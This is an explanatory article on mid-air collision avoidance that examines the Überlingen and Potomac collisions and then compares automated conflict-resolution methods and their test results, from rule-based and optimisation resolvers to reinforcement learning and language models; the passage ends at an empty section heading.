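The lost alert could have prevented the collision. Zurich had set it to appear 120 seconds before aircraft came within 6.5 NM of each other. The Boeing and the Tupolev were closing at about 710 knots and covered the last 6.5 NM in 33 seconds, so the alert would have appeared about 153 seconds before the collision. The controller would have had 50 seconds to start a normal descent in time. The audible alert still worked, but it sounded only once the aircraft were within 6.5 NM.

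The same technical work had shut down the main telephone lines at 21:23. The backup system had a fault, and the controller tried seven times to reach Friedrichshafen about the Airbus. Controllers in Karlsruhe could see the danger and called Zurich eleven times without success. Zurich had not told its neighbours that the lines would be down. Karlsruhe could have transmitted a warning on the international emergency frequency, but its rules required it to coordinate with Zurich first. The BFU thought a warning would probably have confused everyone and would not have prevented the collision.

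One maintenance job was a common cause of failure because it weakened the radar display, the conflict alert and the telephones at the same time, on a night when a single controller was on duty.

### Two instructions in the same second

The controller's first instruction to descend took nearly eight seconds, and just as it ended, the Tupolev's TCAS issued a command to climb. The crew had been discussing the Boeing on their TCAS display for more than a minute and a half. A co-pilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out that the command was to climb, but the instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The Boeing's crew followed their own TCAS command to descend, so both aircraft descended.

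The controller added to the confusion by saying the other aircraft was ahead to the right, when it was ahead to the left. He then saw the Tupolev descending, assumed he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus. His display could not show the Boeing's descent until it updated eight seconds before the collision.

EUROCONTROL's simulations for the investigation showed that the original advisories would have produced a safe vertical distance if both crews had followed them. The crews would probably have done so if the controller had remained silent. His late attempt to restore separation thus defeated the collision avoidance system. ICAO requires the two layers to be compatible because of this danger.

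The Tupolev's crew had some reason to obey the controller. Their flight operations manual described visual lookout and air traffic control as the most important protection against collision, with TCAS as an additional instrument. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a backup to air traffic control. ICAO's documents gave pilots some discretion over how to resolve a conflict, and BFU concluded that the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory.

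The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the TCAS advisory. The systemic causes it named were the poor integration of TCAS into aviation and the failure of Skyguide, the Swiss air navigation company, to ensure continuous staffing at night. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, Skyguide accepted that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide.

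In November 2003, ICAO changed its procedures to say explicitly that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. Engineers had developed the correction to TCAS's reversal logic before the accident, and in simulations it kept the two aircraft apart, provided the Boeing's crew followed the reversed advice. But the European Union did not require version 7.1, which contains the correction, on all the aircraft concerned until December 2015.

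### What a resolver in Zurich would have needed

The conflict was easy to resolve, because the two aircraft were at the same level on crossing paths, both had working transponders, and there was enough time for an ordinary change of level. A resolver that compared their radar tracks could have sent the Tupolev down to FL 350, the level its flight strip already gave for a later part of the route. If it had relied only on the filed routes, it could have missed the conflict, which the flight strips did not show.

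Keeping an automated resolver working during the maintenance would have been harder. Zurich's main radar computer kept running, but the technicians had disconnected it from the controllers' displays. A resolver on that computer could have calculated the right solution but would have had no way to show it to anyone. It would have needed a separate connection to the controller or directly to the aircraft, and a way to warn people that its normal connection had failed.

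An automated resolver would also have needed authority to act. The software in Karlsruhe detected the conflict with 25 seconds left for a normal descent, but the controllers there could not give instructions to aircraft under Zurich's control, so a better detection algorithm would not have helped. Two centres that use resolvers would have to agree in advance whether one may act when the other does not answer, and how to avoid giving contradictory instructions.

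An automated resolver that detected the conflict as late as the controller did could have repeated his mistake. Even a fast resolver that ordered the Tupolev down 43 seconds before the collision would have contradicted the TCAS advisory issued seven seconds later. The designer therefore has to decide how soon before a likely TCAS advisory vertical instructions become too risky. A turn would not directly contradict a TCAS II advisory, but it would have to begin before the advisory. Automatic reports of advisories would also have mattered, because radar would have revealed the Boeing's descent far too late. TCAS could already transmit these reports to the ground in 2002, but control centres had not activated the function.

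An automated resolver would not have corrected the contradictory TCAS rules or repaired the telephones. It might have compensated for the missing second controller, but managers could also have used it to justify officially allowing controllers to work alone at night. If it had then failed, a single controller, already busy with another aircraft, would have had to take over without warning.

### Washington, 29 January 2025

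An airliner operated by PSA Airlines for American Airlines was approaching Reagan National Airport at night with 64 people on board. A US Army Black Hawk helicopter with a crew of three was flying south along the Potomac River on a training flight. The two aircraft collided about half a mile from the airport, and nobody survived. It was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

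The airliner was going to land on runway 1, straight ahead. To make room for departures, the controller asked its crew to use runway 33 instead. This meant turning right over the east side of the river and then left towards the runway, across Route 4, a published helicopter route.

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 260 | The controller clears the airliner to circle and land on runway 33 |
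| 117 | The controller tells the helicopter's crew about the airliner, 6.5 NM away. They report it in sight and ask to separate themselves visually, and the controller approves |
| 26 | A conflict alert begins in the control tower |
| 20 | The controller asks whether the helicopter's crew can see the airliner. The airliner's crew receives a TCAS traffic advisory |
| 17 | The controller tells the helicopter's crew to pass behind the airliner, but a brief transmission from the helicopter blocks most of the message |
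| 15 | The helicopter's crew again reports traffic in sight, and the controller again approves visual separation |
| About 1 | The airliner's crew sees the helicopter |
| 0 | The aircraft collide about 278 ft above sea level |

### A route that left 75 feet

The strategic layer had failed long before that evening. Helicopters on this part of Route 4 were supposed to fly no higher than 200 ft along the river's east bank. An aeroplane on the normal descent path to runway 33 would pass only about 75 ft above a helicopter at that height, and closer if the helicopter was further out over the river. That is less than the 100 ft vertical limit for a near mid-air collision, so two crews could have had one while both were flying as the charts intended.

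The helicopter was about 78 ft above the route's maximum altitude when it was hit, an error as large as the planned gap. The NTSB found that the Army had not adequately taught its pilots how far off a barometric altimeter could be while still within tolerance. The published route also had no side boundaries. Most of the Army pilots investigators interviewed believed that staying below the maximum altitude would keep them clear of airliners, but the FAA had not designed the route to provide separation. Airline charts did not show the route.

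FAA rules required an annual review of helicopter routes, but the agency could produce no records of such reviews for Washington. Controllers had repeatedly raised concerns and data on close encounters existed, but the FAA did not act on either. Controllers therefore continually had to make up for a badly placed route through their tactical work.

### Why seeing the aircraft was not enough

Controllers at Washington relied heavily on visual separation to keep traffic moving. The FAA set no minimum distance for aircraft separated visually, so controllers could run the helicopter route beneath the approach despite the small vertical gap. Visual separation also gave the main task of keeping aircraft apart to a helicopter crew flying low at night with night vision goggles.

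When the helicopter's instructor first reported the airliner in sight, it was one of five aeroplanes approaching from the south, all appearing as lights above a bright city. The controller had said the airliner was "circling" to runway 33, but that word did not come through on the helicopter's recording. The NTSB concluded that the crew did not expect the airliner to cross their path and never positively identified it. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's commander saw the correct aircraft 56 seconds before the collision, but in the dark he could not judge its height or path well enough to avoid it. A report of "traffic in sight" is therefore weak evidence of separation, even when the pilot is looking at the right aircraft.

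The controller was handling both helicopters and aeroplanes, a job normally split between two positions in busy periods. The crews used different frequencies, so each could hear the controller but not the other crew. He did not tell the airliner's crew that a helicopter was converging with them, although the rules on visual separation required him to.

The conflict alert sounded 26 seconds before the collision. About six seconds later, the controller responded with a question, then gave the instruction that the helicopter's crew did not fully receive. He did not issue either crew a safety alert, the urgent warning that FAA rules provide for aircraft in unsafe proximity. Conflict alerts were common in the tower, and investigators could hear them behind 18 of the controller's radio transmissions from the half hour before the collision. Controllers said the alerts often sounded for aircraft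 that were moving apart. The alert also looked and sounded the same however severe the conflict was, so it did little to help a busy controller pick out the dangerous one.

### Warnings that the crews did not receive

The airliner's TCAS issued a traffic advisory at about 450 ft above the surface. It could not issue a resolution advisory because it suppresses them near the ground. The crew heard "Traffic, traffic" but received no instruction and no clear indication of how serious the conflict was. The helicopter had no collision avoidance system.

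The NTSB simulated the encounter with ACAS Xa. The current version would have issued its traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier than TCAS did. With a lower altitude limit for resolution advisories, ACAS Xa would have given the crew manoeuvre instructions and reduced the risk of collision by more than 90%. This figure applies only to this accident. A lower limit could cause unnecessary manoeuvres close to the ground on other flights, so the NTSB asked the FAA to evaluate the change before requiring it.

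A cockpit display fed by ADS-B In could have warned both crews much earlier. In the simulations, it alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. The airliner had no such display. The helicopter's crew carried tablets that could display traffic, but Army pilots did not usually watch them while flying low on these routes, and the tablets' audible alerts did not reach the pilots' helmets. The helicopter was also not broadcasting its own position through ADS-B, because its transponder was installed with the wrong settings. ADS-B In therefore works best when other aircraft transmit reliably, although US ground stations can also relay radar positions.

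In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB listed first the FAA's placement of the route and the agency's failure to review it and act on warnings. It also blamed the system's overreliance on visual separation, the helicopter crew's failure to apply it effectively, the tower team's high workload and the Army's failure to explain altimeter errors. The limits of the warning systems were contributing factors. GAPPAC lists a similar weakness, mixed equipment, among the pressures on TCAS and STCA.

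### The FAA and Congress respond

The FAA restricted the airspace immediately after the accident. On 14 March 2025, three days after an urgent recommendation from the NTSB, it removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts. It also banned the use of runway 33 during certain helicopter flights. These measures removed that crossing, but the NTSB made 50 new recommendations in its final report, 33 of them to the FAA. They included better conflict alerts, vertical separation between helicopter routes and airport approaches, and ADS-B In wherever aircraft must already broadcast through ADS-B.

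According to *NTSB* (Ryan, 2026), an article on the aviation news site AVweb, the NTSB had judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable by September 2026. The FAA had not said whether it would require ADS-B In. It had finished reviewing helicopter routes in four cities and was reviewing routes in six more.

Congress had been working on the equipment requirement separately. Ryan (2026), in *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*, describes two competing bills. The Senate passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, and the House passed the ALERT Act in April 2026. The NTSB had objected to the original House bill partly because it did not fully adopt the ADS-B In recommendation.

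On 17 November 2026, leaders of the two transport committees announced an agreement in principle that aircraft equipped to broadcast through ADS-B must also be able to receive it. Walsh (2026), in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, reported the next day that negotiations over military aircraft were continuing. Those negotiations matter because one of the two aircraft in the Washington collision was military. The agreement still had to become law, and airlines would then need time to install the equipment.

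### What a resolver over the Potomac would have needed

Visual separation set no minimum distance for a resolver to check, so the resolver's designers might have treated the helicopter crew's report as proof of separation. The resolver would then have dropped the conflict 117 seconds before the collision. The same tower used minima of half a mile to a mile for helicopters flying under special rules in poorer weather. A resolver could have applied a similar distance on a clear night, at least until it had independent evidence that the crew was following the right aircraft.

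The software would also have needed to know that the airliner had changed runway. The airliner was south of the airport, so a prediction based on its original approach would have shown it landing on runway 1. With the new clearance entered, the software could have predicted long before the conflict alert that the two aircraft's paths would cross. The simplest solution was to hold the helicopter north of the approach for a minute or two while the airliner landed. Telling the helicopter to stay at 200 ft would not have been sound, because altitude errors could have eliminated the 75 ft vertical gap.

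The instruction then had to reach the crew, and a resolver that assumed it had would have made the same mistake as the controller. The helicopter crew's reply did not repeat the words "pass behind", and software that compared the reply with the instruction could have detected the omission. But with only 15 seconds left, another exchange might not have prevented the collision. An earlier instruction to hold, with a complete readback required, would have left time to correct a blocked transmission.

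A resolver would not have moved Route 4, taught Army pilots about altimeter errors or made the FAA review its data. If it had held back a helicopter every time the paths crossed, close encounters would have become rare, and the bad route might have looked safe until the software failed. Operators therefore need to record how often a resolver intervenes at each place, as well as how often aircraft lose separation. Hundreds of interventions at the same crossing would be a reason to redesign the route.

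## Automated conflict resolution algorithms and their test results

Suppose airliner A flies east and airliner B flies north, both at FL 350 and 480 knots. A is 80 NM from the point where their tracks cross, and B is 82 NM away. If nobody acts, they will pass 1.4 NM apart in about ten minutes. This is a conflict under a 5 NM minimum, and a resolution algorithm has to find an instruction that removes it.

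If B slows to 450 knots at once, A gets further ahead before B reaches the crossing, and they pass about 5.1 NM apart. That leaves almost no margin. If B flies 460 knots instead, because the wind differs from the forecast or the crew slows down less than instructed, the distance is only about 3.9 NM. If B slows to 450 knots a minute late, it is 4.7 NM. For speed changes that begin at once, the distance follows from the two speeds, v_A and v_B:

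closest distance = |82 × v_A − 80 × v_B| / √(v_A² + v_B²)

A resolver can find a solution by trying standard manoeuvres, solving an optimisation problem, or applying what it has learned from simulated traffic.

### Trying out standard manoeuvres

Researchers have tried to automate controllers' decisions since the 1970s. Heinz Erzberger's team at NASA developed the best-known trial-and-error resolver. *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) credits the team with combining conflict resolution and arrival management, and with testing them in large simulations of heavy traffic.

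The program proposes a manoeuvre of a kind that controllers use. A trajectory predictor calculates the path that would follow, including the return to the route, and a conflict detector compares it with the paths of all other known aircraft. If the detector finds a conflict, the program adjusts the manoeuvre or tries another. Among the manoeuvres that pass, it prefers one that causes little delay. For A and B, the trials might look like this:

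| Instruction, carried out at once | Closest distance | Meets the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| B slows to 460 knots | 3.9 NM | No |
| B slows to 450 knots | 5.1 NM | Yes |
| A slows to 450 knots | 2.3 NM | No |
| B turns 5° right, towards A's path ahead | 3.6 NM | No |
| B turns 5° left, to pass behind A | 6.4 NM | Yes |
| B descends to FL 340 | 1,000 ft vertically | Yes |

Each candidate manoeuvre must keep at least the minimum separation to pass. A designer who wants more margin can raise the required distance. At 7 NM, only the descent would pass. The calculation is quick, and in a sector with 20 aircraft, testing 12 manoeuvres takes 228 comparisons of paths. But the program can find only the kinds of solution that its programmers thought of. If it settles one conflict at a time, its solution for A and B may leave no room to solve the next conflict.

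Hawk is a recent rule-based resolver from Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS (the main British air traffic service provider), the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. Its developers drew the rules from interviews with controllers and training materials (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026, *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*). A decision tree applies one set of rules to keep aircraft separated and another to shorten their routes and bring them closer to their cruising levels.

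### Mathematical optimisation

The designers of an optimiser state what it should minimise and which conditions must hold, and a program called a solver searches for the best values, so no list of manoeuvres is needed. For A and B, the task could be to change B's speed as little as possible while keeping the closest distance at 5 NM or more. The formula then gives two permitted speed ranges. B can pass behind A at about 451 knots or less, or in front at about 537 knots or more. The higher range is too fast for most airliners at that level in still air, so the solver chooses 451 knots.

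A solver that minimises speed changes leaves exactly 5 NM between the aircraft, because any greater distance would require a larger speed change. The separation minimum is a hard constraint, so the solver cannot reduce separation below it to cut delay. But the constraint applies to the predicted paths, so designers have to include a margin for wind and timing errors in it.

The gap between the two permitted ranges makes such problems difficult because the solver must choose which aircraft in each pair goes first. Mixed-integer programming represents each such choice as a variable that is 0 or 1. Ten aircraft make 45 pairs and therefore 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, combinations. Good solvers rule out most of these without examining each one, but computing time can still rise steeply with traffic. A solver that runs to completion can prove that no better solution exists in its model, or that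 the model has no solution.

Tomlin and colleagues calculated the situations from which an aircraft could no longer be sure of avoiding a conflict, and derived manoeuvres that stay clear of them. These manoeuvres guarantee safety as long as the aircraft behave as the model assumes. ORCA, a method from robotics, divides the avoidance between both aircraft. In the example, A could speed up by about 15 knots and B slow down by 15 to stay about 5 NM apart. If B slowed down but A kept its speed, they would pass 3.2 NM apart.

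Project Bluebird's optimiser, Falcon, represents each aircraft's plan as a series of waypoints and levels. It uses an evolution strategy called CMA-ES, which generates random variations of a plan, scores them and concentrates the next batch around the best ones. This method can handle complicated aims that do not fit a simple equation, but it does not guarantee that the final plan is the best one.

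### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, developers let a program control simulated traffic, then score the outcome and adjust the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. They have to define the state, actions, reward and training, as Li and colleagues did for their resolver.

The state, which is the information the resolver receives at each step, covers the controlled aircraft, the direction of its destination and the three nearest other aircraft. The resolver receives no information about a fourth aircraft, even one on a collision course, until that aircraft becomes one of the nearest three.

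The resolver can instruct the aircraft to turn 5° left or right, raise or lower its speed by 50 knots, and move up or down one level, or it can leave any of these unchanged. Combining these instructions gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible actions.

The resolver earns a reward of 1 point when the aircraft reaches its destination. It loses 0.001 points for every step, 0.5 for a loss of separation and 1 for a near mid-air collision, which also ends the flight.

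Training took 10,000 simulated flights. A neural network called the actor chooses the actions, and others, called critics, estimate the total reward each action will eventually bring. The program corrects these estimates as results come in and uses them to make the actor more likely to choose actions with high estimated reward. The developers started with three other aircraft and increased the number to 36 in twelve stages. The resolver moved up a stage when it succeeded on at least 90 of its last 100 flights.

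Training also uses a discount factor, which makes later rewards and penalties count for less. At a common value of 0.99, a penalty loses 1% of its weight for each step after the decision, so the effect depends on the length of a step. If a loss of separation is ten minutes away, its penalty keeps 82% of its weight with 30-second steps, 37% with 6-second steps and only 0.2% with 1-second steps. Training with short steps would therefore do little to reinforce early action, unless the reward also penalises *predicted* losses of separation.

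The current wave of this research began in about 2019, when Brittain and Wei trained a resolver to keep aircraft 3 NM apart on fixed routes by changing only their speeds. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, credit that study with showing that the approach could work. They criticise much of the later research for leaving out climbs and descents and ignoring how many instructions a resolver sends.

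### Constraint, penalty or filter

Li and colleagues first write the separation minimum as a constraint that two aircraft at the same level must be at least 10 km apart. For training they replace it with a penalty, because a resolver that may break the rule at first can explore more manoeuvres. The penalty for one loss of separation equals the penalty for 500 steps of delay. A detour of 20 extra steps incurs a penalty of 0.02 points, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of a loss of separation by more than 4 percentage points. A resolver that maximised this reward perfectly would accept a 3% risk of losing separation to save those 20 steps, which Doc 4444 does not allow.

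The way the penalty changes with distance also affects what a resolver learns. Aziz and Wei (2026), in *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, trained a resolver for slow aircraft that can hover. Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, trained one for delivery drones. Together with the two resolvers above, they show four ways to turn a distance into a penalty:

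| Resolver | Penalty for being too close |
|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 0.5 anywhere from 0.2 to 10 km, and 1 below 0.2 km |
| Aziz and Wei | Rises steadily from zero at 5 NM to its full value at 500 ft, with 100 for a near mid-air collision and a separate penalty for a predicted loss of separation |
| Carvell and colleagues (action stacking) | Depends on the *predicted* closest distance, and grows as the aircraft approach each other |
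| Sharifi and colleagues (drone fleets) | Rises steadily from zero at 500 m to 0.1 at 100 m, then jumps to 1 |

Li's penalty is the same at 1 km as at 9 km, so the resolver gains nothing by increasing the distance between aircraft from 1 km to 9 km. In the drone study, the penalty for passing at 101 m is a tenth of the penalty for passing at 99 m, so training puts far more weight on avoiding near mid-air collisions than on keeping the larger distance.

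The action-stacking penalty changes smoothly across the 5 NM separation minimum. It multiplies a term for urgency by e^(−(d/5)²), where d is the predicted closest distance in nautical miles. This factor is 0.38 at 4.9 NM, 0.35 at 5.1 NM and 0.02 at 10 NM. Training therefore encourages separations well above 5 NM when they sacrifice little other reward, but hardly distinguishes a small infringement from just meeting the minimum. The design still has an advantage over penalising only actual losses of separation, which Carvell and colleagues warn would permit decisions that controllers would consider extremely unsafe, as long as the aircraft happen to miss each other.

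Developers can also leave the learned part unchanged and filter its output. If the learned part proposed 460 knots for B, a separate program would predict a distance of 3.9 NM, reject the instruction and request another. The separation minimum is then applied as in the trial-and-error method. The filter needs a fallback for when it rejects every instruction, and it cannot correct errors in the positions or forecasts it uses. Li's resolver has a filter, but mainly to exclude actions that the aircraft cannot perform. All four resolvers still handle separation through penalties.

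### What the learned resolvers had to do

The four tests differ so much that their results do not form a ranking:

| Resolver | Separation distance | Is it ICAO's? | Traffic | Simulator | Compared with | Test runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 10 km (5.4 NM) | No, a Chinese area control standard | One controlled aircraft among 24, 36 or 48 others | Purpose-built | Four other learned resolvers | 1,000 at each density |
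| Aziz and Wei | 5 NM | The number is, but ICAO did not set it for hovering aircraft | Up to 20 aircraft, usually at 60 to 120 knots | BlueSky | One other learned resolver | 1,000 |
| Carvell and colleagues (action stacking) | 5 NM | Yes | Two Boeing 757s at FL 300 | BluebirdDT | The same method with more actions | 100 |
| Sharifi and colleagues (drone fleets) | 500 m | No | 20 drones from two companies | BlueSky | Hand-written rules and random actions | 300 |

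BlueSky is an open-source traffic simulator, and BluebirdDT is Project Bluebird's simulation of British airspace. None of the four uses the number of conflicts as a performance measure, so their results cannot show what share of conflicts each resolver solved.

Li's resolver chooses actions with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. It starts with random scores for the 27 actions and removes the noise in ten steps. The researchers wanted it to keep several good solutions available, such as a turn and a descent, instead of settling on one. It had fewer losses of separation and near mid-air collisions than any of the other learned resolvers:

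| Other aircraft | Flights with a loss of separation: diffusion / best other | Flights with a near mid-air collision: diffusion / best other |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.2% / 0.7% | 0% / 0% |
| 36 | 0.7% / 4.3% | 0.3% / 2.0% |
| 48 | 2.8% / 7.2% | 1.2% / 3.0% |

More timeouts partly offset the improvement. With 48 other aircraft, 4.7% of the diffusion resolver's flights ran out of time before reaching their destination, compared with 0.3% for a resolver trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that limits how much each update can change the program. The PPO resolver had near mid-air collisions on 6.4% of flights. The two therefore completed almost the same share of flights, 94.1% for the diffusion resolver and 93.3% for PPO, but failed in different ways. It is also unclear how much the diffusion model contributed, because an ordinary network that scores 27 separate actions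 can also rate several of them highly.

The simulation is too coarse to show how safe the resolver is. The other aircraft never manoeuvre, and each step represents about 30 seconds. In that time, two aircraft crossing at right angles at 800 km/h can get about 9 km closer, so if the program checks distances only once per step, it will miss most passes within 0.2 km. The stated step length is also doubtful, because successful flights took 258 to 302 steps on average. At 30 seconds per step, that is more than two hours in a square that an aircraft at 800 km/h crosses in half an hour. Either the steps are shorter than stated or the resolver sent aircraft on very long detours.

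At the highest density, at least 30% of the flights that lost separation ended in a near mid-air collision. If aircraft flew straight and passed each other at random distances within 10 km, only 2% would come within 0.2 km. Therefore, once separation was lost, this resolver often failed to recover it or changed level into another aircraft's path.

### Few near mid-air collisions, long losses of separation

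Aziz and Wei wanted a resolver that would work in airspace that was not in its training. They trained it on two routes that crossed at random angles, for the equivalent of about 75 days of traffic. It advises each aircraft to speed up by 5 knots, slow down by 5 knots or hold its speed. Its network is a transformer, the design used in language models, and treats every nearby aircraft as one item in a list, so the resolver can handle any number of aircraft. Early learned resolvers had a fixed limit.

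The resolver was then tested on new layouts. Where three routes merged, aircraft spent an average of 30 seconds per run in loss of separation under the best version, summed over all pairs of aircraft, compared with 225 seconds under an older learned resolver. Where the merged route then met a four-way intersection, the times were 97 and 556 seconds. Speed control suits such layouts because the aircraft only have to arrive at the same point at different times.

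On random routes, the resolver did much worse. Aziz and Wei tested networks with one, two and three layers:

| Network | Near mid-air collisions per run | Time in loss of separation per run |
|---|---|---|
| Older design | 0.012 | 25 minutes |
| Transformer, one layer | 0.003 | 26 minutes |
| Transformer, three layers | 0.009 | 28 minutes |
| Transformer, two layers | 0 | 33 minutes |

The two-layer network had no near mid-air collisions, but its aircraft spent the longest time in loss of separation. Aircraft under the network with the most near mid-air collisions spent the shortest. The two-layer network would therefore rank as the safest if only near mid-air collisions were reported, but last under ICAO's rules for separation provision. It seems to have avoided the closest encounters by slowing aircraft down, while leaving them within 5 NM of each other for long periods.

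These figures partly depend on the separation distance chosen. An aircraft at 110 knots takes nearly three minutes to fly 5 NM, and ten aircraft that cannot turn or climb may be unable to stay that far apart in a circle 60 NM across. Authorities could well decide that such aircraft need less separation, but they would have to justify the smaller distance, and the resolver would need new tests against it. In the random-route test, the program could remove an aircraft that had lost separation and was able to stop. This kept runs from getting stuck but probably reduced the recorded danger. The researchers assumed perfect position data and communication throughout.

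### When the resolver talks too much

A controller can turn an aircraft 70° with one instruction, but a resolver trained with small steps may order seven turns of 10°. Letting it choose from every possible heading would avoid this, but a large set of actions slows training. To get large turns without slowing training, Carvell and colleagues trained the resolver with 10° turns and a penalty for frequent instructions, which encouraged it to send instructions in bursts. At each decision, the software queries the resolver repeatedly while simulated time is paused, adds up the identical turns, and sends the crew the total.

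When the resolver only had to guide two aircraft along their routes, this worked well. Without the penalty, it sent 113 instructions per half-hour run. The penalty reduced the number to 14.5, and stacking the turns reduced it to 7.2. A resolver with 37 actions, which could order turns of up to 90° directly, sent 6.3.

Keeping the aircraft apart was much harder. After about 60 hours of training, the stacking resolver lost separation in 1 of 100 runs, and the version with 37 actions lost it in 9. The stacking resolver sent an average of 81 instructions per run, and the 37-action version sent 126. Over half an hour, 81 instructions for two aircraft is one every 22 seconds. If each call and readback took 10 seconds, the radio would be busy almost half the time. One displayed run needed only seven instructions and kept the aircraft 18 NM apart, but it was far from typical.

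The comparison shows that a smaller set of actions helps when training time is limited, but not that learning is a good way to separate two aircraft at the same level. A trial-and-error resolver with accurate predictions would probably find a suitable heading for such a pair almost every time, so it would have been a more demanding comparison.

### Learned drones against rule-based drones

In the drone study by Sharifi and colleagues, two companies each send ten drones along routes over Frisco, Texas, that merge at two points and cross at a third. Each drone can only speed up, slow down or hold its speed. The study includes hand-written rules based on traffic on merging and crossing routes, the distance to the next waypoint and the nearest drone behind. The companies train their resolvers separately and do not share them.

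In one set of tests, the second company had slower drones with shorter-range sensors. In the other, all the drones were the same:

| Resolvers of the two companies | Near mid-air collisions per run, different drones | Near mid-air collisions per run, same drones |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and rules | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Learned and learned | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Learned and rules | 0.006 | 0.14 |

A near mid-air collision here means that two drones come within 100 m of each other. The study trains the resolvers to keep drones 500 m apart but does not report how often they fail, so its figures provide little evidence of how well the resolvers maintain separation.

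The learned resolvers had fewer near mid-air collisions, but their drones also flew more slowly. With identical drones, a flight took about 7.5 minutes when both companies used learned resolvers and 5 minutes when both used rules. Some of the extra safety may come from accepting more delay, and rules with more cautious settings might achieve part of it. A fair comparison would adjust both methods to the same average delay before counting near mid-air collisions.

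The combination of a learned resolver and a rule-based one was the safest in both sets of tests. A likely reason is that the rules stayed fixed during training, so the learned resolver could adapt to a partner whose behaviour did not change. When both resolvers learned, each had to adapt to a partner that kept changing. If several companies or control centres introduce resolvers, testing each one alone will not show how they behave together.

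### Language models on conflict resolution

Sharifi, Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction*, used the same rules to train a language model. They turned more than 38,000 simulated drone situations into written descriptions, each paired with the action the rules would choose, and trained Qwen-Math-7B, a small open model, to give the same answers. On situations it had not seen, its agreement with the rules rose from 27% to 88%. A different version, trained by rewarding the best of several answers, reached 53%.

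In BlueSky, the model controlled ten drones and the rules controlled the rest, with ten runs for each of three layouts. Before training, the model's drones had 3.4 to 4.0 near mid-air collisions per run. After training on the rules' answers, they had 1.0 to 1.9, and 52% to 77% of them finished without one. Drones controlled by the version trained with rewards had 1.7 to 3.0 per run.

These results show that training helps, but not that the language model outperforms the rules it learned from, because the study includes no runs in which those rules control every drone. In the mixed-fleet tests, on a different layout, drones following similar rules finished without a near mid-air collision about 93% of the time or more. The model needs about 0.2 seconds for each drone, so 30 drones would take 6 seconds if it handled them one at a time. Its answers can get worse if the description is worded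 differently. Larger and newer models may do considerably better, since this one was small enough to run on two consumer graphics cards.

In 2024, a research team connected a language model to simulator commands and let it resolve conflicts without human help, according to *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026). The 2026 study itself tests whether nine models can speak like a controller. Together, the models produced 19,440 replies to a real pilot's radio calls from a sightseeing flight around San Francisco Bay.

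The replies usually had the right form but often lacked the right content. In one case, the model only acknowledged the call when it should have ended the radar service and given the pilot a new frequency. Errors also built up over the conversation as a model read its own earlier replies. Adding more rules to its instructions generally made it worse, but an example of another flight helped. The closed models tested, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are no longer the most capable available. The problem still matters for a resolver that communicates by voice, because the crew can't fully carry out a solution if the message leaves part of it out.

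### How British instructors graded Hawk and Falcon

Project Bluebird tests its resolvers on exercises from the course that NATS gives to new controllers. Carvell and colleagues let Hawk and Falcon practise on about 30 exercises, then gave each of them three half-hour examinations that the developers had kept hidden. NATS instructors watched and graded the results, and a certified assessor made the final judgement:

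| Skill | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

The assessor noted that both resolvers kept aircraft separated throughout, but they failed on safety because they had not *ensured* separation. NATS teaches controllers to ensure separation by giving instructions that will keep aircraft at least 5 NM or 1,000 ft apart even if the controller says nothing more, the wind changes or a pilot reacts slowly. The assessor listed one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation for Hawk.

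In the opening example, slowing B to 450 knots gives a predicted distance of 5.1 NM, which would probably count as a success in a simulation. An instructor would object that a wind error of 10 knots could cause a loss of separation. Sending B down to FL 340 protects against that error, because the vertical distance does not depend on when the aircraft reach the crossing. The speed reduction would still pass the tests of Aziz and Wei's resolver and of the action-stacking resolver, which both use 5 NM.

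Human grading can be inconsistent, so the researchers asked at least seven instructors to score the same 19 recordings, some by trainees and some by software. The instructors' agreement was 0.64, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is complete agreement, and their scores were as consistent for the software as for the trainees. The simulation reproduced trainees' flights closely, with average horizontal errors of about a quarter of a nautical mile or less.

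The examinations are easier than real control work. They do not test radio communication, because the software sends its instructions directly to the simulator. They also omit checks of an aircraft's reported altitude, so a resolver could pass without being tested on false altitudes that can defeat several layers of protection at once.

The same Project Bluebird simulator also supports tests in which controllers can question a resolver, intervene and replay what happened, according to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026). *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) examines how controllers judge the explanations from Hawk and Falcon. Falcon's display marks the aircraft that matter to a decision and draws the planned path, so a controller can judge whether a proposed clearance makes sense before using it.

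### Where rules and optimisation still do better

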